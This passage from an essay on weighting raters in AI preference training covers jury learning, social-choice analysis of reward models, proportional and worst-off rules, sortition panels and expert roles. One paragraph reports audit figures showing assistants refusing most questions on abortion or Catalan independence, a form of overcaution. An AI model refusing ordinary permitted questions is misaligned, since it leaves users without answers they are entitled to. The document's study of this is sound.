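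A fixed budget would discourage raters from exaggerating their stakes, because points used on one comparison would be unavailable for the others. Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca proposed in 2014 that everyone should have the same total voting power and divide it among the decisions that affect them. A developer could similarly give each rater 100 points to divide among all comparisons. Angell and Huseby reject equal totals because a person's say on one decision would then depend on how many other decisions affect her. A rater who is the target of abuse in fifty comparisons could put only two points on each, while someone who is the target in one could put all 100 on it.

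Developers could instead base weights on facts that are harder to exaggerate, such as whether a rater receives the benefit in question. But they would have to ask for proof, and some of the people with the most at stake, such as undocumented migrants, would have good reason to refuse to give it.

### Whether unequal votes make people unequal

Kolodny and Elizabeth Anderson, another philosopher who thinks people should relate as equals, object that unequal votes would create unequal relations. Bengtson (2020), in *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism*, replies that people can still relate as equals if their votes are weighted by what they have at stake. He argues that equal votes can also create unequal relations. If a white majority always votes together and a black minority always loses, members of the minority may come to see themselves as inferior.

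*One person, one vote and the importance of baseline* (2022) extends this reply with a thought experiment in which everyone has one vote except the worst-off person, who has two. It is hard to believe that the extra vote makes everyone else inferior, or that people would relate more equally without it. One might insist that having equal votes is part of relating as equals. The article answers that even one defender of this view accepts that, under some conditions, people can have more votes at certain ages, as long as everyone has the same number over a lifetime.

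The argument refutes the claim that any departure from equal votes makes people unequal. But a single extra vote for the worst-off person is a very mild departure, and everyone can see the reason for it. Secretly giving some raters five times the weight of others is harder to defend. One advantage of weights based on stakes over Mill's plural votes is that they change with the question. The user with hearing loss counts for more on talking speed, and someone else does on the next question. If the same group had more at stake in nearly every question, its extra power would become permanent. Even so, people could more easily accept less weight because they have less to lose than because a company thinks they have worse judgment.

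Alternatively, people may be owed enough of a say, though not necessarily an equal one. Bengtson and Nielsen (2025) defend this view in *Having enough of a say*, but point out that a vote's worth depends on how many votes others have. A person with one vote is a dictator if nobody else has any, and nearly powerless if everyone else has two. A person's stake is a fact about her alone, but, as with competence weights, her share of the total weight depends on everyone else's weight.

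### Stake and competence in judging abuse

When raters judge whether a chatbot's answers are abusive towards Muslims, Muslim raters have more at stake because abusive answers would hurt them. They may also judge better, having heard the same phrases before and learned what the speakers meant. Both are reasons to give them more weight, but the two reasons lead to different weights.

If Muslim raters are right about the meaning of such phrases 90% of the time and other raters 75% of the time, the log-odds rule gives each Muslim rater twice the weight. If they also have five times as much at stake, the proportionality principle gives them five times the weight. Training could bring the other raters up to 90%, which would remove the competence-based reason for giving Muslim raters more weight but not the stake-based one.

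Competence and a personal stake don't always go together. A researcher who isn't Muslim but has studied anti-Muslim slang for ten years has competence without the same stake, while a Muslim teenager who has never heard a particular phrase has the stake but doesn't know what it means. The developer should rely on the researcher to explain the phrase, but her knowledge gives her no special claim to decide how much hostility Muslims should have to put up with. The teenager has the stronger claim to be heard on that question. Asking raters only whether an answer is "abusive" mixes the question of what the phrase means with the question of how much hostility is acceptable.

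Anyone whose post a filter wrongly deletes as abusive also has something at stake, whether or not they belong to a targeted group. Under the proportionality principle, they too have a claim to some power over what the filter treats as abusive.

### Jury learning

In *Jury Learning* (2022), Gordon, Patel and colleagues built an early system that let developers give affected groups more weight. They worked on toxic-comment classifiers, before chatbots became widespread. Developers usually trained such classifiers on the majority's label for each comment, so the largest group of raters decided what counted as toxic.

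Their data came from 17,280 raters and covered 107,620 social media comments. Five people scored each comment from 0 (not toxic) to 4. Gordon and colleagues trained a model to predict how each individual rater would score a new comment, using the text, the rater's previous scores and characteristics such as gender, race and political affiliation. The system then works as follows:

1. A developer specifies a jury, usually of twelve, for example six women and six men.
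2. The system draws many juries of this kind at random from the raters.
3. It predicts each juror's score for the new comment and averages the scores within each jury.
4. It takes the median of these averages as the verdict.

The jury's makeup can also change with the comment. In one illustration, six seats stay the same, and the other six go to women if the comment contains "#metoo" or to Black jurors if it contains "#blm". This comes close to Brighouse and Fleurbaey's requirement that weights depend on the decision, although the developer chooses the number of seats without measuring anyone's stake.

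The system can also search for the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a verdict. Suppose the predicted scores are 1.4 for women and 0.8 for men, and a comment counts as toxic if the average is above 1. A jury of six women and six men averages 1.1 and calls it toxic. Giving two of the women's seats to men lowers the average to exactly 1, so the comment no longer counts as toxic. The developer can then see that the verdict depends heavily on who is on the jury.

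The model's predictions of individual scores were off by 0.61 points on average for comments not used in training, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that makes one prediction for everyone. The standard classifier was much less accurate for Black raters (1.12) than for Asian raters (0.83), while jury learning nearly closed this gap (0.65 and 0.62). A version that used raters' groups but not their individual identities was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from treating people as individuals.

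Gordon and colleagues also asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and analysed the choices of 16. Non-White people's share of these juries was 2.9 times their share of the raters in the original data, and non-binary people's share was 31.5 times theirs, partly because so few of the original raters were non-binary (at most about 3%). Most of the moderators deliberately added members of the groups that the sample comments targeted. The juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments, which shows that weights can matter in practice, but not that the new verdicts were better. A sample of 16 is also too small to show much about what moderators in general would choose.

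The researchers give reasons based on both stake and competence for choosing jurors. They suggest more seats for women and Black people because these groups are often targets of harassment, and they say that LGBTQ+ people may be better informed about transphobic comments.

Jury learning predicts how jurors would judge a comment without showing it to them, so they have no actual say, even when the prediction is right. This may be enough if the developer wants evidence of what people think, but it doesn't give anyone a chance to object to the verdict or change their mind.

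### Recent work with affected groups

No weighting of this kind can include people who are missing from the data. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) tested three ways to correct a hate-speech classifier after raters had labelled its training data, and none restored its accuracy on disputed posts. It concludes that affected communities need to take part in the labelling itself. It also describes how classifiers misjudge slurs that a community has reclaimed. Members of a targeted group can therefore be harmed both by reading abuse and by having their own posts removed.

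Giving a targeted group more weight doesn't always make a filter stricter. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did, but more often missed harm in content about Asian people. The study describes outsiders as overestimating or underestimating harm, which assumes that insiders are right. That assumption is reasonable if raters are judging how much a remark hurts members of the group, but it needs more support if they are judging what the speaker meant, because insiders can be wrong about that.

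*Activating the Annotator* (2026) asks raters how relevant their identity or experience is to each post, on a scale from 1 to 5. Most readers would take the posts for policy or cultural commentary, but someone from the targeted group would plausibly read them differently. The researchers chose posts where background was most likely to matter, so they treat the effects they measure as an upper limit for ordinary data. The relevance scores could help a developer find raters who notice things that others miss. They would be a poor measure of stake, because a post can feel relevant to someone whom it barely harms. Raters would also have a reason to give high scores if doing so earned them extra weight.

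Members of a group also disagree among themselves. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) argues that simply comparing insiders with outsiders hides these differences, especially over slurs that some members have reclaimed and others still find painful. A developer can avoid part of the problem by weighting individuals instead of giving the group a single vote. Suppose twelve raters judge a remark. The four who belong to the group it targets have a weight of 5 each, and the other eight have a weight of 1. If the four agree, they win by at least 20 to 8. If they split evenly, their votes cancel and the other eight decide, even though the remark may matter far more to the two members who lose than to anyone who outvoted them.

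## What counting people equally means in a trained reward model

A developer who rejects unequal weights, whether for competence or for stakes, still has to decide what counting people equally requires. Equal weights make the raters' inputs equal, but how often the trained model gives the answers that different raters prefer also depends on how hard the developer trains it and which answers the raters compare.

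### From 60% of raters to 98% of answers

Suppose 100 raters each compare answers A and B once, with equal weights, and 60 of them prefer A. A reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss fits this share, so A's reward is higher than B's by log 1.5, or about 0.41. Reinforcement learning then turns this gap into behaviour. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a formula for the result, which in the notation used earlier is

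π(A) ∝ π₀(A) × exp(r(A) / β)

Here π₀(A) and π(A) are the probabilities of answer A before and after training, and β, the regularisation strength, is the size of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The symbol ∝ means the probabilities still have to be scaled to add up to one.

If the starting model is neutral between the two answers, the odds in favour of A after training are 1.5 to the power of 1/β. When β is 1, the model gives A 60% of the time, which matches A's support among the raters. When β is 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1 and the model gives A about 98% of the time. The 40 raters who prefer B still have 40% of the total weight, but the model gives B less than 2% of the time. These figures assume that training reaches its optimum.

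The result also depends on the starting model. If that model gives B nine times out of ten, the trained model gives A 14% of the time when β is 1 and 87% of the time when β is 0.1. So β, which looks like a purely technical setting, can determine whether the people whose writing shaped the starting model outweigh the 60 raters or hardly matter.

Even when raters have equal weights, each one's influence also depends on how the others split. Suppose the starting model is neutral, the penalty weight β is 0.1, and 100 raters are split evenly between answers A and B. If one rater switches from B to A, A's share of the model's answers rises from 50% to 60%. If 60 raters already prefer A, the same switch adds about half a percentage point. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a near tie with no penalty, where a tiny shift in opinion flips the model from always giving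 one answer to always giving the other.

### Why pooled judgments behave like a Borda count

When there are only two answers, the one that most raters prefer gets the higher reward. With three or more, it may not. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century Frenchman Jean-Charles de Borda:

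BC(a) = the average, over the other answers b, of P(a preferred to b)

where P(a preferred to b) is the share of raters who prefer a to b.

When the loss is as low as possible, the reward model's predicted average win rate for each answer equals the answer's actual average win rate. Raising an answer's reward always raises its predicted win rate, so answers with higher actual win rates must have higher rewards. The proof assumes unlimited data, an equal chance of comparing any pair, and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any reward. Real training only approximates these conditions.

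*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. Two rank them red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Red wins 7 of the 15 pairwise judgments, blue wins 6 and green wins 2. Red therefore gets the highest reward, although three of the five people like blue best and blue is the Condorcet winner, meaning it would win a vote against either of the other colours. Red's reward works out about 0.3 higher than blue's, so with a neutral starting model and β at 0.1, the trained model answers "red" 95% of the time and "blue" 5%.

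This isn't obviously unfair, since two people rank blue last and nobody ranks red last. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda favours broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones. They also report the usual criticism, that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones. If a chatbot has to give everybody the same answer, a bland compromise may be the best it can do.

Green's effect on the result is harder to defend. If the developer leaves green out, blue beats red by three votes to two. Everyone prefers red to green, so green could be just a slightly worse paraphrase of red. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models generate many such near-copies, so an answer's reward can depend on how many versions of it happen to be in the data. Whoever chooses which answers to compare can therefore change the winner without changing anyone's weight.

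Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If blue's three supporters falsely claim to prefer green to red, red's score falls from 7 to 4, green's rises to 5, and blue wins with 6. Honest raters then have less influence than they would if everyone were honest, even though they have the same weight as these three.

Pooling also loses information about how much people care. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers. Most come from well-off families and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a form of US government aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of students each lose 1 unit of utility from reading this irrelevant information, and the other 20% each gain 10. Mentioning the grants then gives an average gain of 1.2. But 80% of students prefer answers that omit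 the grants, which gives those answers a reward lead of log 4. If the starting model is equally likely to mention or omit the grants and β is 0.1, the trained assistant mentions them in about one in a million answers.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the average benefit from such comparisons, however many there are, because a mild preference and a desperate one can lead to the same choice. They also show that, under a mild further condition, pooling ranks answers by their average benefit if people's differences from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. The Pell Grants example doesn't meet the same-distribution requirement because nearly all the disagreement is about one kind of answer.

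Many developers replace the raters' split on each comparison with the majority's choice before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, this changes the implicit rule from Borda to Copeland, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head votes they win. Blue would then come first, but the reward model could no longer distinguish a 60 to 40 split from a unanimous vote.

### Voting axioms that reward learning breaks

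Borda and Copeland both treat raters interchangeably, so equality among raters gives a developer no reason to prefer either. Social choice theorists compare voting rules by their axioms, which are conditions that a reasonable rule should meet. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, apply two of them to reward models:

- Pareto optimality: if every rater prefers answer a to answer b, the reward model ranks a above b.
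- Pairwise majority consistency: if one ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model is able to produce that ranking, it does produce it.

Borda meets the first condition but not the second. In the colour example, majorities support the ranking blue, red, green, but Borda puts red first.

Reward models that can't give each answer just any reward can break both. Ge and colleagues study linear reward models, which score an answer by adding up its features:

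r(a) = θ₁x₁(a) + θ₂x₂(a) + …

where each x measures a feature of the answer and each θ is a coefficient that training sets. They prove that if a developer picks the coefficients by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss, or any of a wide class of similar losses, there are cases that violate both axioms. This holds even if every rater supplies a complete and honest ranking.

Training can overrule a unanimous preference. To illustrate the idea behind their proof, suppose one answer has slightly less humour and slightly more detail than another. Most raters like humour but like detail far more. The rest dislike humour and don't care about detail. Everyone therefore prefers the more detailed answer. But the reward model's coefficients also have to fit much bigger disagreements about other answers, and the best overall fit may reward humour and give little credit for detail. The less detailed answer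 then gets the higher reward.

Training on the majority's choices restores majority consistency, but Ge and colleagues prove that any linear rule using only those choices can still violate a unanimous preference. They propose a rule that satisfies both axioms. It fills the ranking from the top, choosing for each position the answer with the most head-to-head wins among those the reward model can put there, and it never places an answer above one that everyone prefers to it.

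The unanimity result probably matters less in practice, because the theorem takes the features as fixed, while large reward models learn their own. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical, and they don't show how often a commercial reward model goes against a preference that all its raters share. The failure to follow majorities is more general, since even a perfectly flexible reward model has it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) seems right to conclude that every training objective of this kind is in effect a collective decision rule.

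### What pooling different preferences costs on average

One could accept that pooling ignores some majorities if it at least made users better off on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, test this with a measure called distortion. It is the best average utility that any model could achieve, divided by the average utility that the trained model achieves, for the population where this ratio is worst. Each user's utility from an answer lies between 0 and 1, and users choose x over y with probability

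σ(s × (u(x) − u(y)))

where u is the user's utility and s measures how reliably choices follow it. With s at 5, a user who gets 1 from one answer and 0 from another chooses the better one 99% of the time.

If each user makes only one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

(s / 2) × (1 + e⁻ˢ) / (1 − e⁻ˢ)

which is about 2.5 when s is 5. For any method, then, there is some population in which the trained model achieves only about 40% of the best possible average. The limit gets worse as choices become more reliable. This seems backwards, but occasional slips are useful here because people slip more often when they care less, so the slips reveal how strong their preferences are.

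RLHF does worse than this limit. For large s, its distortion without a penalty is at least about twice as high. With a penalty that keeps the model near its starting point, distortion can grow exponentially with s, and it has no upper bound if the two answers in each pair aren't drawn independently. Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, reaches the limit with or without the penalty. It skips the single reward and looks for a model whose answers no rival model can beat more than half the time:

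max over π, min over π′, of P(an answer from π is preferred to an answer from π′)

These are worst cases, and a real population might lose very little from pooling. Gölz and colleagues' results are a reason to prefer Nash learning if the developer cares about average utility, but Nash learning does nothing for the 40 raters who prefer B, since without a penalty it gives A every time.

### Proportional outcomes and the worst-off group

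The simplest version of equality gives each person the same total weight, so each of a person's n comparisons has a weight of 1/n, as in the earlier example of the prolific rater. This rule doesn't control outcomes, so a minority's share of the answers can be anything from its share of the population down to almost nothing. It also counts strong preferences the same as weak ones.

Kim and colleagues apply equality to outcomes. Let wₖ be the share of people whose favourite answer is k. Their condition, population-proportional alignment, is

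π(k) / wₖ ≥ α for every answer k

where α is a number between 0 and 1. If α is 1, each answer appears exactly as often as people rank it first. A rule called random dictatorship achieves this by picking one person at random and giving that person's favourite answer. But a developer can't apply it using only pooled comparisons, because different populations can produce the same data. Suppose half the people rank A, C, B and the other half rank B, C, A. Every pair then splits evenly, and nobody's favourite is C. If half rank C, A, B and half B, A, C instead, every pair again splits evenly, but now C is the favourite of half the people.

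Kim and colleagues therefore use an upper limit on each answer's support:

uₖ = the lowest share of people who prefer k to any one other answer

π(k) = uₖ / Σⱼ uⱼ

At most uₖ of the people can have k as their favourite, because those people would prefer k in every comparison. In the 60/40 example, the rule gives A 60% of the time. In the colour example, it gives blue 60%, red 40% and green nothing, which is exactly proportional. When there are three answers and people split evenly on every pair, the rule gives each answer a third of the time, so an answer that is nobody's favourite may appear as often as the others.

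The drawback is that the model often gives an answer most people would reject. Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee proportionality and also always choose a Condorcet winner. In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, their rule's choice beat a random film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for standard RLHF. But under their rule each film got on average at least 49% of its proportional share, whereas under RLHF some films got nothing. When they fine-tuned a small language model on simulated preferences about writing style, α rose from 0.38 under DPO to 0.50, and the win rate against the original model fell by less than a percentage point, to 84%. They call this initial evidence, partly because they had to use another model to classify the answers.

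Proportional output also helps the minority less than it appears to, because the model gives answer B to 40% of all users, whether or not they want it. If users have the same preferences as the raters, a proportional model gives users their preferred answer 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while a model that always answers A does so 60% of the time. The rule is plainly wrong for questions of fact, since a false belief about a dose shouldn't appear in 40% of answers just because 40% of raters share it. It makes more sense when variety is valuable in itself, such as when a chatbot suggests baby names.

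*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* proposes using several reward functions that split between answers in the same proportions as the raters. In the 60/40 case, about 60% of the reward functions would favour A. Each reward function leads to its own model, so if users could choose among the models, B's supporters could get B every time.

A third approach protects whichever group does worst. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train the language model to maximise

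min over groups g of E[r_g(answer)] − β × KL(π, π₀)

where r_g is a separate reward model for group g, E is the average over the model's answers, and KL measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. The groups come from an algorithm that assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each reward model on its own raters, and repeats. At each step of the later training, the developer finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the language model in that group's favour.

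Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate raters from two groups with different tastes. When the groups were equally large, an ordinary reward model predicted one group's choices with 67% accuracy and the other's with 70%. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing. In another test at the same ratio, the majority preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 55% of the time, and the minority did so 45% of the time. Their own method raised these figures to 57.5% and 60%, so the majority had no measurable loss. But this test used only 50 prompts, and GPT-4 again simulated the raters.

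Their rule ignores how many people are in each group. If each group gets 1 from its preferred answer and 0 from the other, the model gives A and B half the time each, even if 99 people want A and one wants B. If one group is worse off than the rest whatever the model does, only that group's preferences count. The developer also decides how many groups to look for, and people whose tastes don't form a group may get no protection.

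It is also unclear what "worst off" means here. Adding 5 to all of one group's rewards leaves its predicted choices unchanged, but the group may no longer be the one with the lowest reward. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that affine combinations, roughly weighted averages, are the only way of merging rewards that leads to the same best model for every set of rewards consistent with the data. To protect the worst-off group, a developer therefore needs a way to compare groups, which raters' choices between answers don't provide.

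The table shows how much the results differ for the same raters. The first two rows use a neutral starting model, and the others use no penalty. For the worst-off group in the colour example, a first choice counts as 1, a second choice as 0.5 and a third choice as 0.

| Rule | 60 prefer A, 40 prefer B | Colour example |
|---|---|---|
| One person, one weight, β = 1 | A 60% | Red 51%, blue 38%, green 11% |
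| One person, one weight, β = 0.1 | A 98% | Red 95%, blue 5% |
| Nash learning | A 100% | Blue 100% |
| Proportional | A 60% | Blue 60%, red 40% |
| Worst-off group | A 50% | Red 67%, blue 33% |

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a preliminary test with simulated raters. The makeup of its jury and the choice of voting rule could substantially change the results, particularly when the jurors' preferences differed.

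### Training on a panel chosen by lottery

All these rules take the pool of raters as given. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, try to correct the pool with the kind of lottery that selects citizens' assemblies. They use PRISM, a public dataset of conversations in which people scored several language model answers to each of their own messages. Unlike most preference datasets, PRISM also records the raters' demographic details. Sana and colleagues turned the scores into 57,750 comparisons by 1,394 raters.

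Quotas match the panel to American adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. With a tolerance of 10% around each target, the largest possible panel had 145 members. Many panels meet the quotas, so an algorithm called LEXIMIN sets the probability of drawing each one. It makes the lowest chance of selection among all raters as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. Raters who are the same on all seven attributes have equal chances of selection.

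They use this lottery in two ways. In the Hard Panel method, they draw one panel S of k members and train only on its comparisons:

L_hard = (1 / k) Σ_{i in S} Lᵢ

Here Lᵢ is rater i's average loss per comparison, so each member counts equally however many comparisons they made. In the Soft Panel method, they keep all the raters and weight each by πᵢ, the probability that the lottery selects them:

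L_soft = (1 / k) Σᵢ πᵢLᵢ

The selection probabilities add up to k, which is 145 here. Averaging the Hard Panel loss over all the panels the lottery could draw gives exactly the Soft Panel loss.

Sana and colleagues trained Llama models of three sizes with DPO, setting β to 0.1, the lower of the two values in the 60/40 example. For comparison, they also trained models on all the data without weights (Full PRISM) and on data from a subset of raters that PRISM marks as representative of the United States (US-Rep). They tested the models against the 75 clauses of the public constitution from Huang and colleagues' study. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each clause (3,000 in all), then ranked the models' answers to each question five times in random order. The table shows results for the largest models. Each score is the average number of rival models, out of four, that a model beat.

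| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| US-Rep | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| Full PRISM | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | 0 | 0 | 1.49 |

The order was the same for all three model sizes and under six ways of combining the rankings. In direct comparisons between the largest models, the Hard Panel model beat Full PRISM 61.8% of the time and US-Rep 57.6%. The Soft Panel model beat Full PRISM only 52.0% of the time, with a 95% interval from 50.6% to 53.4%. Its lead in score grew with model size, from 0.04 to 0.08.

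It is unclear how much of the Soft Panel's small lead comes from representing the public better. Both panel methods average each rater's comparisons, while Full PRISM applies no weights, so raters who made more comparisons count for more. The lead might come entirely from removing that advantage. A run on all the raters with equal weight per person would have separated the two explanations.

The Hard Panel's large lead over the Soft Panel is also puzzling, because both methods aim at the same mixture of people. The lead may partly reflect chance in which panel was drawn, since the main experiment used only one and the confidence intervals don't show how much another would have changed the result. Another possible reason is that the developers trained every model for the same number of steps, so the Hard Panel model saw each comparison about 20 times and the Full PRISM model about twice. Sana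 and colleagues found that models trained on the smaller datasets had changed more. When they shortened the training to correct for this, the order stayed the same and the gaps shrank slightly.

The panel resembled Americans in age or religion, but only 56 of its 145 members were located in the United States, and the others lived in Britain or elsewhere. Sana and colleagues acknowledge this compromise and the limits of an automated judge. Many of the public's principles, such as being impartial, are also fairly uncontroversial, so a model could score well by being better in general without representing Americans any better.

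*Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, the version for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, adds a second dataset and tests other panel sizes and weighting functions. It is more cautious and calls the correction "useful but dataset-dependent". The Hard Panel remains strongest on PRISM, while the Soft Panel is more competitive when drawing a panel discards a lot of higher-quality data. On PRISM, drawing a panel discarded 90% of the comparisons, so the loss could be considerable where good judgments are scarce. A developer should probably compare both methods on its own data before choosing.

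### Whether any rule guarantees an individual something

Under all of these rules, as under any rule that counts people equally, how much a person or group counts depends on other people. Under the proportional rule, a group's share of the answers falls if people who disagree with it join the pool. Under the worst-off rule, a group gets priority only while other groups are better off. A rater's weight in the Soft Panel depends on how many similar people are available. If a panel reserves ten seats for people over 75 and twenty are in the pool, each has a 50% chance of being selected when no other quota affects the selection. If twenty more people over 75 join, the chance falls to 25%.

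Random dictatorship comes closest to guaranteeing each individual something. Among 100 people, each person's favourite answer appears at least 1% of the time, whatever the others prefer, but among 1,000 people that minimum falls to 0.1%. The guarantee also covers only favourites, so it doesn't help someone who would accept any answer except one.

The worst-off rule makes the lowest group's reward as high as possible, but it doesn't set a fixed minimum for everyone, and the highest possible minimum may still be very low. It also averages over a group's members and over many prompts, so a model can serve a group well on average and still publish one member's home address. That person's complaint doesn't depend on how well the model treats anyone else.

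## How the standards conflict and how they can be combined

Competence weighting, equal counting and stake weighting all give the same verdict when every rater chooses the same answer and nobody has a negative weight. They conflict when the people who know most, the people with most to lose and the majority are different people. This can happen with questions about the dose of a medicine, an offensive joke or a political dispute, and Coyne also recommends treating these kinds of questions differently.

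### Three questions under three rules

Two pharmacists and three parents compare two answers about the dose of a child's medicine. The pharmacists are right 90% of the time and the parents 60%. Both pharmacists choose answer A, and all three parents choose B. Under the log-odds rule, A wins by 4.4 to 1.2, and if both answers were equally likely to be right beforehand, A has a 96% chance of being right. Under equal counting, B wins by three votes to two. B also wins under stake weighting, because the parents have sick children and the pharmacists have little to lose. But the parents' stake is in getting the right dose, so they should want the developer to overrule them. If B wins, the child has a noncomparative complaint, meaning one that doesn't depend on how anyone else was treated.

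Lay raters may well find it hard to tell good medical answers from bad ones. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople gave three chatbots' medical answers uniformly favourable ratings. The ChatGPT answers that physicians found more accurate tended to be harder for the laypeople to understand. But the sample is tiny, and for Gemini the laypeople's trust did rise with accuracy.

Parents can also have complaints that pharmacists can't settle. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026) showed people in urban India transcripts from a chatbot that wouldn't prescribe medication. Several thought a consultation without a prescription had no value, and one asked why anyone would take time off work for it. A pharmacist can judge whether the child needs a tablet, but a dosing test doesn't measure what a worried parent needs from the conversation.

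Suppose twelve raters decide whether a chatbot should tell a joke about deaf people. The three deaf raters say yes, because they think it makes fun of hearing people who shout at them. Two hearing raters agree, but the other seven find it offensive on deaf people's behalf. Equal counting blocks the joke by seven votes to five, even though none of the deaf raters are offended. If members of the targeted group count double for competence and five times as much for stake, as in the earlier example of abuse towards Muslims, the joke passes by 8 to 7 under competence weighting and by 17 to 7 under stake weighting.

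The political question is whether an assistant should recommend voting for rent control. Of 100 raters, 30 tenants say yes, while 5 landlords and 65 homeowners say no. With equal counting, the assistant stays neutral by 70 to 30. If ratings are weighted by stake, and tenants and landlords have five times as much at stake as homeowners, the assistant recommends voting for rent control by 150 to 90. Competence weighting gives no result here because there is no answer key, and an economics test would be a poor substitute.

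The table gives each rule's verdict, followed by the people who can still complain about it.

| | Competence weighting | Equal counting | Stake weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | A: parents who needed other help | B: the child who gets the wrong dose | B: the same child |
| Joke | Tell it: hearing users who find it cruel | Block it: deaf people whom others overruled | Tell it: deaf users who dislike it |
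| Rent control | No verdict: anyone who fails a substitute test | Stay neutral: tenants | Take sides: users who oppose rent control |

The tenants' complaint about neutrality is weaker than it looks. They have a lot at stake in rent control but much less in whether a chatbot recommends it, and they can still vote for it. An assistant that campaigned for them would also give the panel's winners a second way to influence an election in which they can already vote.

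### Different rules for different questions

No single rule handles all three questions well, so a developer could use competence weighting for the dose, stake weighting for the joke and equal counting for the political question. Coyne's separate pipelines are one way to do this. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) instead suggests that each AI system follow standards suited to its social role, negotiated by everyone with a relevant interest. This works best for specialised systems, since most people have a fair idea of what a pharmacy's assistant is for, but a general-purpose assistant may get all three questions from the same user.

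Someone also has to sort the questions, and AI systems already treat them differently. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) reports how often six systems refused to answer questions on several topics. Claude refused 92% of the time on abortion and 96% on Catalan independence, while GPT refused 7% of the time on abortion and never on Catalan independence. On climate change, five of the six systems never refused and the sixth refused 16% of the time. The companies may not have drawn up a list of contested topics, but the effect on users is the same as if they had.

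How a developer classifies a question can also decide the result. Tenants win if the developer treats rent control as a question for the people whose housing costs depend on it, while owners win if it is treated as a question for everyone. A developer who knows how each group leans can therefore pick the classification that gives the result they want.

A vote on how to classify questions would itself need a voting rule, a problem Steingrüber and Baum point out about democratic procedures generally. The problem is smaller for some questions. People who disagree about a dose usually agree that pharmacists should check it, so classifying the question doesn't reopen the dispute. But people also disagree about whether abortion is mainly a medical or a moral question, and their answers are closely tied to their views on abortion itself. A developer can at least publish the classification before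 collecting any judgments and let outsiders challenge it.

### Experts on facts and panels on values

A developer can also divide the work on a single question. Steingrüber and Baum break a decision about a model's behaviour into three steps: finding the relevant reasons, measuring how strong each one is, and combining them into a verdict. Experts could handle some of these steps and the public the others.

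Suppose a panel decides that making someone laugh is worth 2 and making a deaf listener feel mocked is worth −10. Experts on Deaf culture, some of them deaf themselves, estimate the probability p that a deaf listener will feel mocked. If the joke otherwise gets a laugh, its expected value is

2(1 − p) − 10p

which is positive when p is less than one in six. If the experts estimate 10%, the chatbot tells the joke. If they estimate 30%, it doesn't. The panel chose the values, but the experts' estimate decides the matter.

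An expert who dislikes the joke and knows the panel's values can work out what number to report to get the outcome they want. The developer can prevent this by having the experts commit to their estimates before they see the values, and the panel commit to its values before it sees the estimates. It is harder to stop experts from influencing which facts come up. A briefing on rent control that covers new construction but leaves out evictions could be accurate in every sentence and still favour one side.

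Experts also disagree with one another. In *PolicyPad* (2025), small groups of domain experts wrote policies for how a model should behave. Legal experts disagreed about whether it should suggest actions to a user, although earlier research had found legal experts unanimously critical of this. A developer who certified only the experts in the earlier research would have thought the question was settled. *PolicyPad* proposes that people whose lives a model affects, such as parents worried about AI companions, should write policies in parallel, to be combined with the experts' versions. Whoever combined them would still have to resolve the disagreement between experts and parents.

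The public seems open to lay panels if their members know something about the subject. In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) asked 3,000 Americans to rate juries that decide whether social media posts are misleading. Respondents had to imagine disagreeing with the jury's decision, which is a sensible test because people who disagree with a decision most need a reason to accept it. They rated expert juries above ordinary lay juries, but they rated lay juries about as highly as experts when the juries were large, were nationally representative or politically balanced, discussed the posts, and consisted of people who had passed a knowledge test.

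Republicans trusted the experts less than Democrats did, but still more than they trusted a basic lay jury. Respondents considered the head of the social media company about as legitimate as a coin toss. These findings are evidence of what people accept, which may differ from what they are owed, but they should worry a company that plans to certify the experts itself.

### Expert vetoes

A veto lets an expert block an answer without choosing its replacement. Steingrüber and Baum mention a version in which the public supplies the reasons for and against a behaviour, and experts may reject some of them. But in ordinary preference data, a rater compares only two answers, so an expert who blocks one selects the other. To avoid this, the developer has to add a third option, such as sending both answers back for rewriting.

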